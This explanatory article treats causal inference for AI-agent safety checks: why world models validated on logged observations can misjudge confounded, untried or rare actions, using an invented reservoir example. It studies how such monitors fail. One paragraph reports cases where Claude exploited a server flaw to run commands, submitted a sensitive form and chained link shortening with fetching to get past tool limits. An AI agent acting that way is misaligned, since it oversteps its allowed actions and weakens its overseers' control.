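# Predicting the effects of novel actions with world models validated on observations

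## World models, validation and the difference between seeing and doing

A world model predicts how a situation will develop, given what has happened so far and what someone does next. Engineers use world models to plan the movements of robots and to train driving software in simulation. A newer use is to vet the actions of an AI agent, a system that acts on its surroundings as well as answering questions. Before the agent carries out a step, a world model predicts what would follow, and the step is blocked if the predicted outcome is dangerous.

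Developers usually test a world model on records of actions that people or machines chose for various reasons. The safety check concerns an action that the agent will impose on the situation, possibly one nobody has ever taken. Accurate predictions of the records may or may not support a prediction about that action. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, gives exact conditions for when they do.

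### What a world model computes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field, define a world model by what goes in and what comes out. At time t the model receives a history h, which consists of every observation up to t and every action before t. It compresses the history into an internal state z. Given z and a candidate action a, it returns a probability distribution:

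p(next state, next observation, reward, safety cost, termination | z, a)

The safety cost is a number that stands for harm. To look further ahead, a planner feeds the predicted state back into the model with another action and repeats, which lets small errors build up.

The internals of world models vary widely. Dreamer, a family of models for controlling agents, learns a compact state that humans may not be able to interpret. MuZero, a planning system, predicts only what its search over possible moves requires and never reconstructs what it observes. Genie generates video that responds to a user's controls. Kori and Russo (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that researchers use the label loosely, applying it to simulators, to predictors of the next observation and even to the implicit knowledge inside a large generative model. For a safety check, the architecture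 matters less than the interface, which takes a history and an action and returns probabilities.

### Scoring predictions against the record

To score such a model, developers hold back part of their recorded data, train on the rest and compare the model's predictions with the outcomes in the held-back part. Suppose a driving model gives a 0.3 probability that a pedestrian will step off the kerb, and the pedestrian does. The penalty is −ln 0.3, about 1.20, under the logarithmic score and (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, under the Brier score. Over many cases, the average penalty under either score is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true conditional frequencies in the data. Developers also check calibration, which means that events the model predicts with 30% probability should happen about 30% of the time.

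Wang and colleagues warn that a good overall calibration figure can hide severe overconfidence about rare hazards, and they recommend separate figures by type of hazard, severity and distance into the future. They also want developers to report results on random splits of the data separately from results on splits where the test routes, maps or objects never appeared in training, because the second kind is a harder test.

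Even a strict split between training and test data doesn't change how people chose the recorded actions. A model may do well on unfamiliar roads, but the drivers on those roads still braked when they saw a reason to. Observational validation means comparing predictions with recorded events in which someone else chose the actions for their own reasons. The behaviour policy is the rule by which they chose, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

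A record also contains only one future for each moment. If the driver braked, the log doesn't show what would have happened if the driver had swerved. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that scores on fixed video cannot establish whether a model predicts the effects of actions correctly. They propose comparing the model's predictions for alternative actions from the same starting point, for instance against a simulator that can replay the scene, though the simulator may leave out the same things as the model. Developers who have only logs need explicit causal assumptions to estimate what the alternatives would have done.

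### What a safety check needs to know

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe a check that runs each time an agent proposes something. The data are transitions: a state s, an action a, the next state s′ and a reward. From these the system works out how plausible various theories of the world are. Under any one theory, the probability of harm from taking a in s is

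P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′, r | s, a) × P(harm | s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and rewards r. Several theories usually fit the data, and they may disagree about harm. The check therefore relies on a cautious theory, the one for which plausibility multiplied by predicted harm is greatest, and rejects the action if the resulting figure is too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had a similar job in mind for Scientist AI, a proposed system that makes predictions and pursues no goals.

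A fuller version came in July 2026, when Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a guardrail that compares the predicted odds of harm if an output goes out with the odds if the system abstains. If the excess passes a threshold, the system withholds the output. (Guaranteed safe AI, the wider programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named, likewise needs a world model that predicts what an AI's output would bring about.)

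Each of these checks depends on the probability of harm, given the history, if the agent does a. This probability is written P(harm | history, do(a)), where do(a), a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the action to a from outside, whatever would normally have determined it. It can differ from P(harm | history, a), the frequency with which harm followed a in similar circumstances on record, because that frequency describes only the occasions on which somebody chose a. Questions about the distribution of outcomes under do(a) are called interventional.

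*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the difference between seeing and doing with a puzzle. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from the expert's choices and their results, but never sees the expert's information. Since every opened box in the data contains a prize, the model correctly learns that P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1, and the same for box 2, and it predicts the expert's results without error. Suppose an agent that doesn't know where the prize is then opens a box. If the model treats the agent's choice like the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box the agent picks. The correct probability is one half, because the agent's choice, unlike the expert's, is not evidence about where the prize is.

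The 2026 proposal by Bengio and colleagues includes this point in its requirements. The predictor must answer questions in which its own released predictions appear inside a do( ), and putting them there may change its estimates of the future but must not change its estimates of the past. Ordinary engineering questions also involve predicting the effects of a change. Zou (2026) observes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model may learn that poor visibility goes together with more collisions, but someone who must vouch for a vehicle needs to know what happens to its safety when visibility deteriorates. Pearl ranks seeing, doing and imagining (asking what would have happened had one acted differently) as three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) named this ranking the Pearl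 causal hierarchy and proved that data from a lower level almost never settle the questions of a higher one.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

To say precisely what do(a) means, one needs a description of how the world produces its data. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use a structural causal model, which has these parts:

- background variables U, which stand for factors outside the model, with a probability distribution P(U);
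- variables V₁, …, Vₙ inside the model;
- one equation for each of these, vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, u), which fixes the value of Vᵢ from its direct causes paᵢ and the background factors.

Each equation represents a mechanism, a stable process by which direct causes determine the value of one variable. To leave Z out of the right-hand side of the equation for Y is to assume that changing Z would not change Y if everything on that side were held fixed.

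The operator do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves all the other equations and P(U) unchanged. The probability of Y under do(x) is defined as the probability of Y in the altered model.

*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic with two treatments. An unrecorded variable U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, represents the patient's age. Physicians give treatment 1 to patients with U below 0.8 and treatment 0 to older patients. A patient recovers if U is below 0.4 − ηX, where X is the treatment and η is a number between 0 and 0.4. If η = 0.1, the clinic's records show that 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover and none on treatment 0 do, so treatment 1 looks far better. But if everyone received treatment 0, the 40% of patients with U below 0.4 would recover, compared with 30% if everyone received treatment 1. Treatment 0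 is therefore better, and it looks worse in the records because the physicians gave it only to patients whom neither treatment could help.

This is confounding, in which an unrecorded factor, here age, influences both the choice of action and the outcome. It doesn't make predictions about the clinic less accurate as long as the same physicians keep prescribing by the same rule.

The surgery is legitimate only if overriding one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. A forecast also needs those mechanisms to persist over time. Bengio and colleagues (2026) make this a formal requirement by assuming that every future variable shares its mechanism with some past variable. They justify the assumption by the constancy of the laws of nature, which is reasonable, but the data may not reveal a mechanism even if it is constant. They acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether a finite dataset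 contains enough information to assess the relevant hazards.

### Identifiability

Developers do not have the equations. They have data, together with whatever they are willing to assume, and the question is whether the two together fix the answer. Pearl and Bareinboim define this as follows. Let A be a set of assumptions, P(M) the distribution of data that a model M produces, and Q(M) the answer to a causal question in that model. The question is identifiable, given A, if for any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy A,

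P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

A question is identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the data also agree on the answer. To show that a question is not identifiable, it is enough to find two such models that disagree on the answer.

The box example gives such a pair of models. In the first, the prize is already in a box and the expert chooses that box. In the second, the expert's choice causes the prize to be in the chosen box, as in a conjuror's trick. Both models produce the same record, with a prize in every opened box. But if an ignorant agent opens box 1, the probability of a prize is 1/2 in the first model and 1 in the second, a reversal that Ortega and colleagues note in passing. More recordings of the expert would not distinguish the two models. To select the first, one has to know from another source that the prize was there before anyone chose.

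That knowledge consists of causal assumptions, which Pearl and Bareinboim say cannot be deduced from non-experimental data. An investigator has to defend them on scientific grounds, although some have consequences that data can contradict. Once the investigator has drawn the assumptions as a diagram of which variables act on which, the three algebraic rules of the do-calculus either turn the interventional question into an expression in observational probabilities or establish that no such expression exists without further assumptions.

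Kori and Russo give conditions under which a world model's prediction for a recorded action is also the prediction for do(a). The outcome recorded under an action must be the one that setting the same action would have produced (consistency). Nothing unrecorded may influence both the action and the outcome once the model's state is given. The action must also have had a non-zero probability of being taken in the relevant circumstances (positivity). Without these conditions, the model's output "is only a predictive conditional".

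Positivity fails for a novel action, meaning an action, combination or sequence that has probability zero in the data. The proposals for safety checks acknowledge this problem. Bengio and colleagues note in a footnote to their 2024 paper that a theory yields transition probabilities only for state-action pairs to which it gives non-zero probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that conditional estimates become undefined when the proposed scenario has a probability of effectively zero, and suggests that the guardrail reject queries with very improbable premises.

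### A reservoir with an AI at the gates

In an invented example, a reservoir stands above a town. Opening its gates early makes room for incoming water and lowers the risk of a flood. Human operators have worked the gates for years, and an AI agent is about to take over. Before the agent acts, a world model trained on the operators' logs will check each proposal for flood risk.

Storms occurred 20% of the time. The operators knew when one was coming and opened the gates in 90% of storms but only 10% of calm periods. The logs record whether the gates were open and whether a flood followed, but not whether there was a storm.

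| | Storm | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of periods | 20% | 80% |
| Operators opened the gates | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of flood, gates closed | 80% | 5% |
| Probability of flood, gates open | 50% | 2% |
| Probability of flood, rapid drain | no record | no record |

A structural causal model of the reservoir has three equations. The weather determines whether there is a storm. The operators' rule sets the gates based on the storm and whatever else influenced the operators that day. The storm, the gates and some unrecorded chance factors determine whether the town floods. When the agent takes over, its choice replaces the operators' rule, while the equations for storms and floods stay the same. The developers of the world model have only the logs, not the whole table that the reader can see.

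The agent now proposes an action that is in none of them, which is to drain the reservoir far faster than the operators ever let water out. Nobody has done this in a storm or in calm weather.

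## Why a model can fit the record and misjudge a familiar action

The effects of a rapid drain are hard to predict because nobody has tried one. But a model that fits the logs can also misjudge the effects of the two things the operators did all the time, opening the gates and leaving them closed.

### Opening the gates looks dangerous

Out of every 100 periods, the gates were open in 26, and 18 of those had a storm. They were closed in the other 74, and only 2 of those had a storm. The flood rates in the logs are therefore:

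P(flood | open) = (0.18 × 0.50 + 0.08 × 0.02) / 0.26 = 35.2%

P(flood | closed) = (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.72 × 0.05) / 0.74 = 7.0%

Now suppose the agent sets the gates and, like the logs, has no information about storms. Its choice doesn't affect the weather, so 20% of periods have a storm whatever it does:

P(flood | do(open)) = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 11.6%

P(flood | do(closed)) = 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20.0%

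Opening the gates lowers the risk of flooding in both storms and calm weather. But in the logs, floods are five times as common when the gates are open, because the operators opened them when a storm was coming.

A world model that learned these logs perfectly would predict a 35.2% flood risk when the gates are opened and 7.0% when they are kept closed. On held-out logs, its predictions would be perfectly calibrated, and no other prediction based on the gates alone would get a better average score. A guardrail that blocks any action with a predicted flood risk above 15% would stop the agent from opening the gates but allow it to keep them closed. If the agent kept them closed, floods would rise from 14.4% of periods, the operators' overall rate, to 20%. Validation on the operators' logs couldn't reveal the mistake, because the operators hardly ever kept the gates closed during storms.

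### The causal hierarchy theorem

A cleverer way of learning from the same logs would not solve the problem. At least three accounts of the reservoir produce exactly these logs, and they disagree about what the gates do:

| Account of the reservoir | Flood risk under do(open) | Flood risk under do(closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Storms cause floods and prompt the operators to open the gates | 11.6% | 20.0% |
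| The operators open the gates at random, and open gates cause floods | 35.2% | 7.0% |
| A hidden factor determines both the gates and the floods, and the gates have no effect | 14.4% | 14.4% |

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this situation is typical. They say that a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy collapses to a lower one if the facts at the lower level determine every fact at the higher level. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost all structural causal models, no level collapses. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

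Observations alone never determine the effects of every possible intervention. For every structural causal model, another one produces the same observations but predicts a different effect for at least one intervention. Experiments, however, can sometimes answer every question about what would have happened otherwise, as when one variable is a coin toss and another copies it.

The proof resembles the last row of the table. If the recorded variables depend on one another, a single hidden factor can reproduce the whole pattern even if no recorded variable affects another. If they are independent, a model can include an effect that doesn't show up in the record. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treatment and recovery are statistically unrelated and half of all patients recover. In one model that fits these data, treating everyone leaves the recovery rate at one half, and in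 another it raises the rate to three quarters.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, also found no system in which observations alone determine the effects of all actions, even among systems with infinitely many variables. For inferences from experiments to counterfactuals, they defined "negligible" exceptions by topology instead of measure. They showed that no number of experiments could statistically verify an assumption strong enough to permit every such inference.

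Bareinboim and colleagues say in a footnote that the theorem isn't a general impossibility result, since much of their field consists of finding assumptions under which observations can answer causal questions. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the errors are. A network trained on observations will end up with one of the many models that fit them, and its built-in biases may happen to lead it to one close to the truth, but the observations can't show whether this has happened.

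### Larger networks and longer logs

A neural network large enough to approximate any function can still fit the observations and be wrong about interventions. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves this for neural causal models, which are structural causal models whose equations are neural networks. For any structural causal model, some neural causal model matches it on observations, interventions and counterfactuals, but training a network to match the observations almost never ensures that it matches the other two. Many settings of the weights fit the observations equally well and give different answers about interventions, and a more flexible network only adds to their number.

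More data doesn't help either, because the three accounts of the reservoir agree on the exact probabilities, not just on a finite sample. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much information can be missing. In one of its constructions, a coin toss determines two layers of m switches each, and all the switches always agree with the coin. Some switches in the upper layer also act on some in the lower layer, but this only becomes visible when someone forces an upper switch off. There are m² possible links. If the links are chosen at random, a method that learns from observations alone has at most a 2^(−m²) chance of getting all the effects right, however large the sample. With five switches in each layer, that chance is about one in 34 million, while five experiments would be enough to find every link.

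Knowing which variables act on which would solve Emadi's switch puzzle, but it isn't always enough when variables share hidden causes. Emadi showed that in another construction, with 2m variables, 2^m different sets of answers about interventions are consistent with both the full observational distribution and the causal diagram.

A more ambitious hope rests on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that large models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of reality. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, objects that a representation learned from observations alone can't distinguish two worlds that look the same but respond differently to interventions. This objection is sound, but it applies only when all the data are observational. If the operators had sometimes decided about the gates by coin toss, and the logs showed when,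 those entries would be a small experiment. Text that reports experimental results also carries information about interventions. A model trained on a mixture of observations and experiments isn't subject to the theorem in its simple form, though we still need some reason to think that the experiments bear on the action in question.

### Adjusting for recorded causes

If the logs had a column for storms, the problem would disappear. One could work out the flood rate separately for storms and calm periods and then average the two rates according to how often storms occur. In general, if z stands for a set of suitable recorded variables,

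P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, z) P(z)

where the sum runs over all values of z. This is the adjustment formula. The ordinary conditional probability is almost the same:

P(y | a) = Σ P(y | a, z) P(z | a)

The formulas differ only in their weights. For open gates, the ordinary formula gives storms a weight of 69.2%, the frequency of storms when the operators had opened the gates. The adjustment formula uses 20%, the overall frequency of storms.

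The variables in z are suitable if none is an effect of the action and together they block every path by which a common cause links the action to the outcome. Adjusting for more variables isn't always safer. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) gives diagrams in which adjusting for one more recorded variable creates confounding.

The three rules of the do-calculus show when such a formula is valid. Each rule permits a change to an expression if the causal diagram meets a certain condition:

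- Rule 1 adds or removes an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome, given everything else in the expression.
- Rule 2 replaces do(a) with the observation a, or the reverse, when nothing but the effect of a itself connects a with the outcome.
- Rule 3 adds or removes an action that has no effect on the outcome.

For the reservoir, one starts by splitting the question by weather:

P(flood | do(open)) = Σ P(flood | do(open), weather) P(weather | do(open))

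Gates don't affect the weather, so Rule 3 turns the last factor into P(weather). Once the weather is known, the operators' choice is linked to the floods only through the gates' effect, so Rule 2 replaces do(open) with "open" in the remaining factor. The result is the adjustment formula, which has no do terms.

Two teams proved in 2006 that the rules of do-calculus are complete, meaning that if they can't remove every do from the expression, no other method can derive the answer from the diagram and the observations. The reservoir operators' logs omit a cause that affects both the gates and the floods, so the rules can't remove every do, and the developers can stop looking for a method that works from the diagram and the logs alone.

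The completeness result assumes that the diagram is correct. If the developers left storms out of their diagram, Rule 2 would let them replace do(open) with "open" immediately, and they would derive the wrong figure, 35.2%, by valid steps. Xia and colleagues' method has the same limitation. Their algorithm trains neural causal models to decide whether an effect is identifiable and, if it is, to estimate it, but someone has to supply the diagram. Tests can sometimes reveal a hidden common cause, but they rely on further assumptions.

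### Logs that contain everything the controller knew

To adjust for confounding, it is enough to record what the people or programs who chose the actions were responding to, even if some causes of the outcome go unrecorded. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate confounding with an example that also shows this. A quarter of patients have an unrecorded natural resistance to a disease. Most of these resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Physicians usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die.

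In the records, 74% of treated patients survive and 32% of untreated ones. But if everyone received the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The blood pressure readings are enough to correct the error. Everyone who had high blood pressure and took the drug survived, as did 1.6% of those who took it with normal blood pressure. About 24% of patients have high blood pressure, so the adjustment formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or 25%. The adjustment works even though resistance isn't recorded, because resistance affected the physicians' decisions only through blood pressure.

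This is the best argument for training world models on observations. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, point out that in fully instrumented simulators, and in many tabletop robot set-ups, the log contains all the information the controller had and the exact action it took. Suppose a program picks its actions using only the recorded history h and some random numbers. Among all the moments with history h, the ones at which it picked a are then a random sample, as if someone had run an experiment. What followed a in those moments is what would follow if someone imposed a, so

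P(y | h, a) = P(y | h, do(a))

This holds only for actions that the program sometimes took after h. For those actions, a world model that predicts the log well also predicts the effects well. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because knowing how the program works supplies the causal assumption that the theorem requires. Logs from a software agent could meet the same standard if they preserved its entire input. The reservoir logs would too if they included the forecasts and whatever else the operators looked at before deciding.

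Yu and colleagues think this favourable case is less common than recent papers imply. Many developers now train world models on videos of people, and the argument fails for these videos for two reasons. First, the camera doesn't record everything the person knew. A cook might pick up a pan with bare hands if the handle feels cool and with a cloth if it feels hot. Nobody in the videos who uses bare hands gets burnt, so a model could learn that bare hands are always safe.

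The videos also don't record actions. Another model has to infer them, often from what changed between one frame and the next. The inferred action therefore depends partly on the outcome, and any errors in it carry over into the world model. Yu and colleagues conclude that the effects of actions are generally not identifiable from such data, even if the experimenter can reset the scene to the same starting point. They add that a claim about those effects is a claim about the whole chain of models.

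A model that produces realistic video may still mispredict the effects of an action. The review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that the leading video generators model physics poorly, and that their performance on physics is unrelated to how realistic their videos look.

### World-action models

A world-action model predicts a future and produces the action that goes with it. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial for roboticists, describes a two-part version. A video model generates a possible future, and an inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from changes in the robot's observations, works out the commands that would lead there. Developers can train the video model on large collections of footage and need recordings with action labels only for the inverse dynamics model. In another version, which *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*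 (2026) calls joint prediction, a single system generates the future and the action together.

It is natural to assume that a robot that imagines the future before it moves is weighing up the consequences of its options. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proved that this is wrong for systems that only learn to imitate demonstrations. Such a system draws a future y from the futures that followed h in the demonstrations, and then draws an action from those that accompanied y. The probability that it takes action a is

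Σ P(y | h) P(a | h, y) = P(a | h)

which is simply how often the demonstrators took a after h. A system that copies their actions directly, with no prediction of the future at all, has the same target.

In the reservoir operators' logs, floods occur in 14.4% of periods. The gates were open in 63.8% of the periods with a flood and in 19.7% of those without one. A world-action model trained on these logs would generate a future with a flood 14.4% of the time, then open the gates at the corresponding rate for each kind of future. Overall, it would open the gates 26% of the time, as often as the operators did. But because its data don't include the weather, it would open them regardless of the weather, and floods would occur in 17.8% of periods instead of 14.4%. Yu also notes that if the demonstrators had private information, an imitator can match how often they took each action and still get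 different results.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect training, and a system that samples futures as they occurred in the demonstrations rather than selecting preferred ones. Dropping the last assumption doesn't necessarily help. If engineers restricted the reservoir system to futures without a flood, it would keep the gates closed 80.3% of the time, more often than the operators did, because closed gates and dry streets went together in the logs. The theorem concerns what such a system learns to do, and Yu doesn't dispute that predicting the future can make training more efficient.

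A world-action model can still contain the information that a safety check needs. If it has learned the joint probabilities of futures and actions exactly, Bayes' rule turns them into P(y | h, a) for any action that the demonstrators sometimes took. This equals P(y | h, do(a)) only if there is no hidden confounding. Yu writes, "Greater model capacity cannot substitute for missing interventions or unrecorded confounders." The engineers must also use the model differently, by fixing a candidate action and predicting what follows.

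You can't tell from the name "world-action model" how the developers intend to use the system. The system in *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model* (2026) starts by imitating demonstrations, then improves by trial and error inside the world model, so Yu's theorem about imitation doesn't cover it. *Hydra-0* (2026) presents a robot system with two modes. The inverse mode takes a desired movement of an object and produces robot commands. The forward mode takes a command and predicts the resulting video, which is the kind of prediction a safety check needs. Whether the forward predictions hold for commands that someone imposes from outside depends on how people or programs chose the commands in the training data.

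## Why the record leaves untried and rarely tried actions open

If the reservoir operators had recorded the weather and everything else that influenced their decisions, confounding would no longer be a problem. The adjustment formula would give the right flood risks for opening the gates (11.6%) and keeping them closed (20.0%), but it still couldn't give the risk for the rapid drain. That calculation requires P(flood | drain, storm), the share of storms with a rapid drain that led to a flood. The operators never drained the reservoir fast during a storm, so this share is zero divided by zero.

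### Two reservoirs with the same logs

Two structural causal models of the reservoir can have the same equation for the weather, the same operators' rule and the same flood risks for open and closed gates, and differ only in what a rapid drain does. In the first model, a rapid drain makes so much room for incoming water that the flood risk falls to 1%. In the second, the water drops faster than the soaked earth embankment can dry out, the embankment fails, and the flood risk is 90%.

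Both models give the probability of a log entry as

P(weather, gates, flood) = P(weather) × P(gates | weather) × P(flood | weather, gates)

For an entry with a rapid drain, the middle factor is zero in both models, so the last factor makes no difference. For any other entry, all three factors are the same in both models. The models therefore assign the same probability to every possible log, however long, and score the same on any held-out logs. An engineer may have good reason to prefer the second model, but it would come from knowledge of embankments rather than from the logs.

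A neural network trained on the logs will still predict a risk for the rapid drain. If its input is the rate of outflow, it may continue the trend from closed gates (20.0%) to open gates (11.6%) and predict an even lower risk for a faster outflow. That prediction would be disastrously wrong in the second reservoir, even though the network would predict held-out logs just as well there as in the first.

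Yu proves that missing actions and hidden causes are separate problems. One part of the proof uses two environments that, like these two reservoirs, differ only in the effect of an action nobody took. The other part shows that hidden causes can leave effects undetermined even if every action appears in the data, as with the open and closed gates in the operators' original logs.

A developer who records everything the operators saw has dealt with hidden causes but may still have no data on some actions. Collecting a wider range of actions can supply that data, but it doesn't deal with hidden causes. The theorem implies only that observations alone can't show whether untried actions are dangerous.

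### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski worked out in 1990 how much observations do establish when one assumes nothing about hidden causes. Take some action a. In the periods when the operators chose a, the logs contain the outcome that a produced. In all other periods, nobody knows what a would have done. The flood risk therefore has two parts:

P(flood | do(a)) = P(flood and a) + P(not a, and a would have caused or allowed a flood)

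The logs give the first part. The second can't be less than zero or more than the share of periods in which the operators did something else, so

P(flood and a) ≤ P(flood | do(a)) ≤ P(flood and a) + 1 − P(a)

The width of this range is 1 − P(a). Longer logs don't make it any narrower. For the reservoir, the bounds are:

| Action | Share of periods | Flood risk, nothing assumed | Flood risk, all causes of the operators' choices recorded |
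|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gates closed | 74% | 5.2% to 31.2% | 20.0% |
| Open the gates | 26% | 9.2% to 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Drain rapidly | 0% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The upper figure for opening the gates is the risk if every period with closed gates would have ended in a flood had the operators opened them. This is absurd given what gates do, but the logs don't rule it out.

These bounds hold whatever the hidden causes are, but they are too wide to be much use. A guardrail with a threshold of 15% could neither approve nor reject any of the three actions. The ranges for open and closed gates overlap, so they don't show which is safer. The misleading flood rates in the raw logs, 35.2% and 7.0%, also lie within the ranges, as raw frequencies always do. Recording the weather narrows the ranges for open and closed gates to a single figure each, but it doesn't narrow the range for the rapid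 drain.

In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) use bounds of this kind to find errors in simulators, and they extend the bounds to sequences of actions. The width is then the probability that the recorded actions differ from the sequence at some step, multiplied by the range of the outcome. They also prove that the bounds can't be narrowed without further assumptions, because for either bound, some process fits the data exactly and has that bound as its true value.

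Long sequences of actions are usually improbable, so their bounds are usually wide. Cornish and colleagues get narrower bounds by looking at particular groups. Physicians adjust treatment as they see how a patient responds, so a course of treatment that is rare overall may be common among patients whose blood pressure fell in a certain way, and the bounds for those patients can be much tighter. This works for groups defined by ranges of a measurement, but for exact values of a continuous measurement, their paper proves, in a simplified setting, that the data add nothing to one's initial assumptions about the possible outcomes.

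### Values, combinations, sequences and kinds

Positivity concerns an action in particular circumstances. If the operators had opened the gates in every storm, keeping them closed would be familiar in calm weather and untried in storms. An action can also be new in itself, in several ways:

- **A new value.** The agent opens the gates to 80%, and the operators never went above 50%.
- **A new combination.** The agent opens the gates while pumping in water from a neighbouring reservoir. The operators had done both, but never at once.
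- **A new sequence.** The agent opens and closes the gates six times in an hour.
- **A new kind of action.** The agent has a channel dug around the embankment. A world model whose only input is the gate setting can't even represent this.

The worst-case bounds run from 0% to 100% for every item on this list, but the items differ in what other knowledge might help. For a new value, there are data on nearby values, which help if one knows that the effect changes smoothly between those values and the new one. For a new combination or sequence, there are data on the parts, which help if one knows how the parts interact. For a new kind of action, there are no data on nearby values or on parts.

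It isn't always obvious which description fits. The rapid drain looks like a new value, since it is only a higher rate of outflow. But if it makes the embankment fail, it starts a process that slower outflow never started, and the recorded rates are a poor guide to that process.

AI agents sometimes take actions their developers didn't plan for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got past a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In other cases, Claude combined two ordinary actions, shortening a link and fetching a page, to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

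The company found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. They show that a developer can't choose validation data by listing the actions the agent is supposed to take. They don't show that a world model would have mispredicted the results, or that nothing similar appeared in any training data.

Records can omit most sequences of actions even when developers know every possible action in advance. Cornish and colleagues tested a simulator of human physiology on the records of 11,094 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They sorted doses of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure into 25 options per hour and looked at the first four hours, which gives 25⁴, or 390,625, possible courses of treatment. Even if no two patients had received the same course, the records would cover only 2.8% of them. The real figure must be lower if physicians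 favoured some courses over others. Over 24 hours there would be about 3.6 × 10³³ possible courses, far more than any hospital system could record.

World models avoid this problem by predicting one step at a time. If the current state contains everything relevant about the past, a model needs only the effect of each of the 25 options in each state, and it can chain these predictions to cover any sequence. It is a strong assumption that the state is this complete. Opening and closing the gates six times in an hour might overheat a motor, and a model whose state doesn't include the motor's temperature would predict the same effect for the sixth opening as for the first. An unusual sequence can also lead to states that are missing from the data. Yu points out that this can happen even if the model has the right causal effects everywhere in its data, because a system that optimises its behaviour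 may reach states outside those data.

For an agent that writes commands or code, nearly every long action is new if one compares the exact text. A world model can only be useful if it treats some differences, such as file names, as irrelevant. File names usually are irrelevant, but deleting a file called "old_draft" may have very different consequences from deleting one called "payroll". Positivity doesn't establish whether the model ignores the right differences.

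### Rare actions

Now suppose the operators did drain the reservoir rapidly, but only once in every thousand periods, and chose those periods by lottery. Positivity holds and there is no confounding, so infinitely long logs would give the right answer. In 10,000 periods, however, the operators would drain it rapidly only about ten times. If none of those drains caused a flood, the true risk could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, because ten drains with that risk would all pass without a flood about 5% of the time.

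A mistake about the drain would also barely change a model's average score. If the model predicts a 1% flood risk and the true risk is 90%, the mistake adds (0.90 − 0.01)², or about 0.79, to the expected Brier penalty for each rapid drain. Averaged over the whole log, it adds 0.0008 to a penalty of about 0.108. In general, if a model's average excess error over the log is δ, its excess error on an action with share P(a) can be as large as δ/P(a).

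Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, proved a related result for actions that vary continuously, like steering. In their theory a hidden state z changes according to

next state = Az + Ba + noise

where a is the action and A and B are fixed matrices. The behaviour policy consists of a regular response to the state plus some random variation, the exploration noise, with variance σ².

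An invented one-dimensional example shows why this noise matters. Let z be a car's distance from the centre of its lane and a the steering correction, and suppose the next distance is Az + Ba on average. The driver always steers by a = −0.5z, and the logs show that the next distance averages 0.6z. These logs fit a car with A = 1 and B = 0.8, since 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and equally well a car with A = 0.7 and B = 0.2. The two cars can behave very differently under another driver. If that driver makes no correction at one metre from the centre, the first car stays one metre away, while the second drifts back to 0.7 metres. As long as the original driver's response never varies, collecting more logs won't show which car is the real one.

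If the driver's hand shakes a little, the steering becomes a = −0.5z + σε, where ε is random with variance 1. The two models then differ by 0.6σε. For σ = 0.1, the mean squared difference on the driver's own actions is 0.0036. If the steering instead varied around the same response with σ = 1, the mean squared difference would be 0.36, a hundred times as large.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens in any world that meets their assumptions. For every δ above zero, some predictor has excess error δ on the recorded behaviour and δ/σ² on actions with the same average response to the state but a variance of 1 in every direction. Here σ² is the variance of the exploration noise, or the smallest variance if the noise differs between directions. A model trained on a robot that moves its arm freely from side to side but rarely up and down may be accurate overall and badly wrong about lifting.

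The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it, so a developer with σ = 0.1 shouldn't expect the error to grow by a factor of exactly 100. The error could also be larger than δ/σ².

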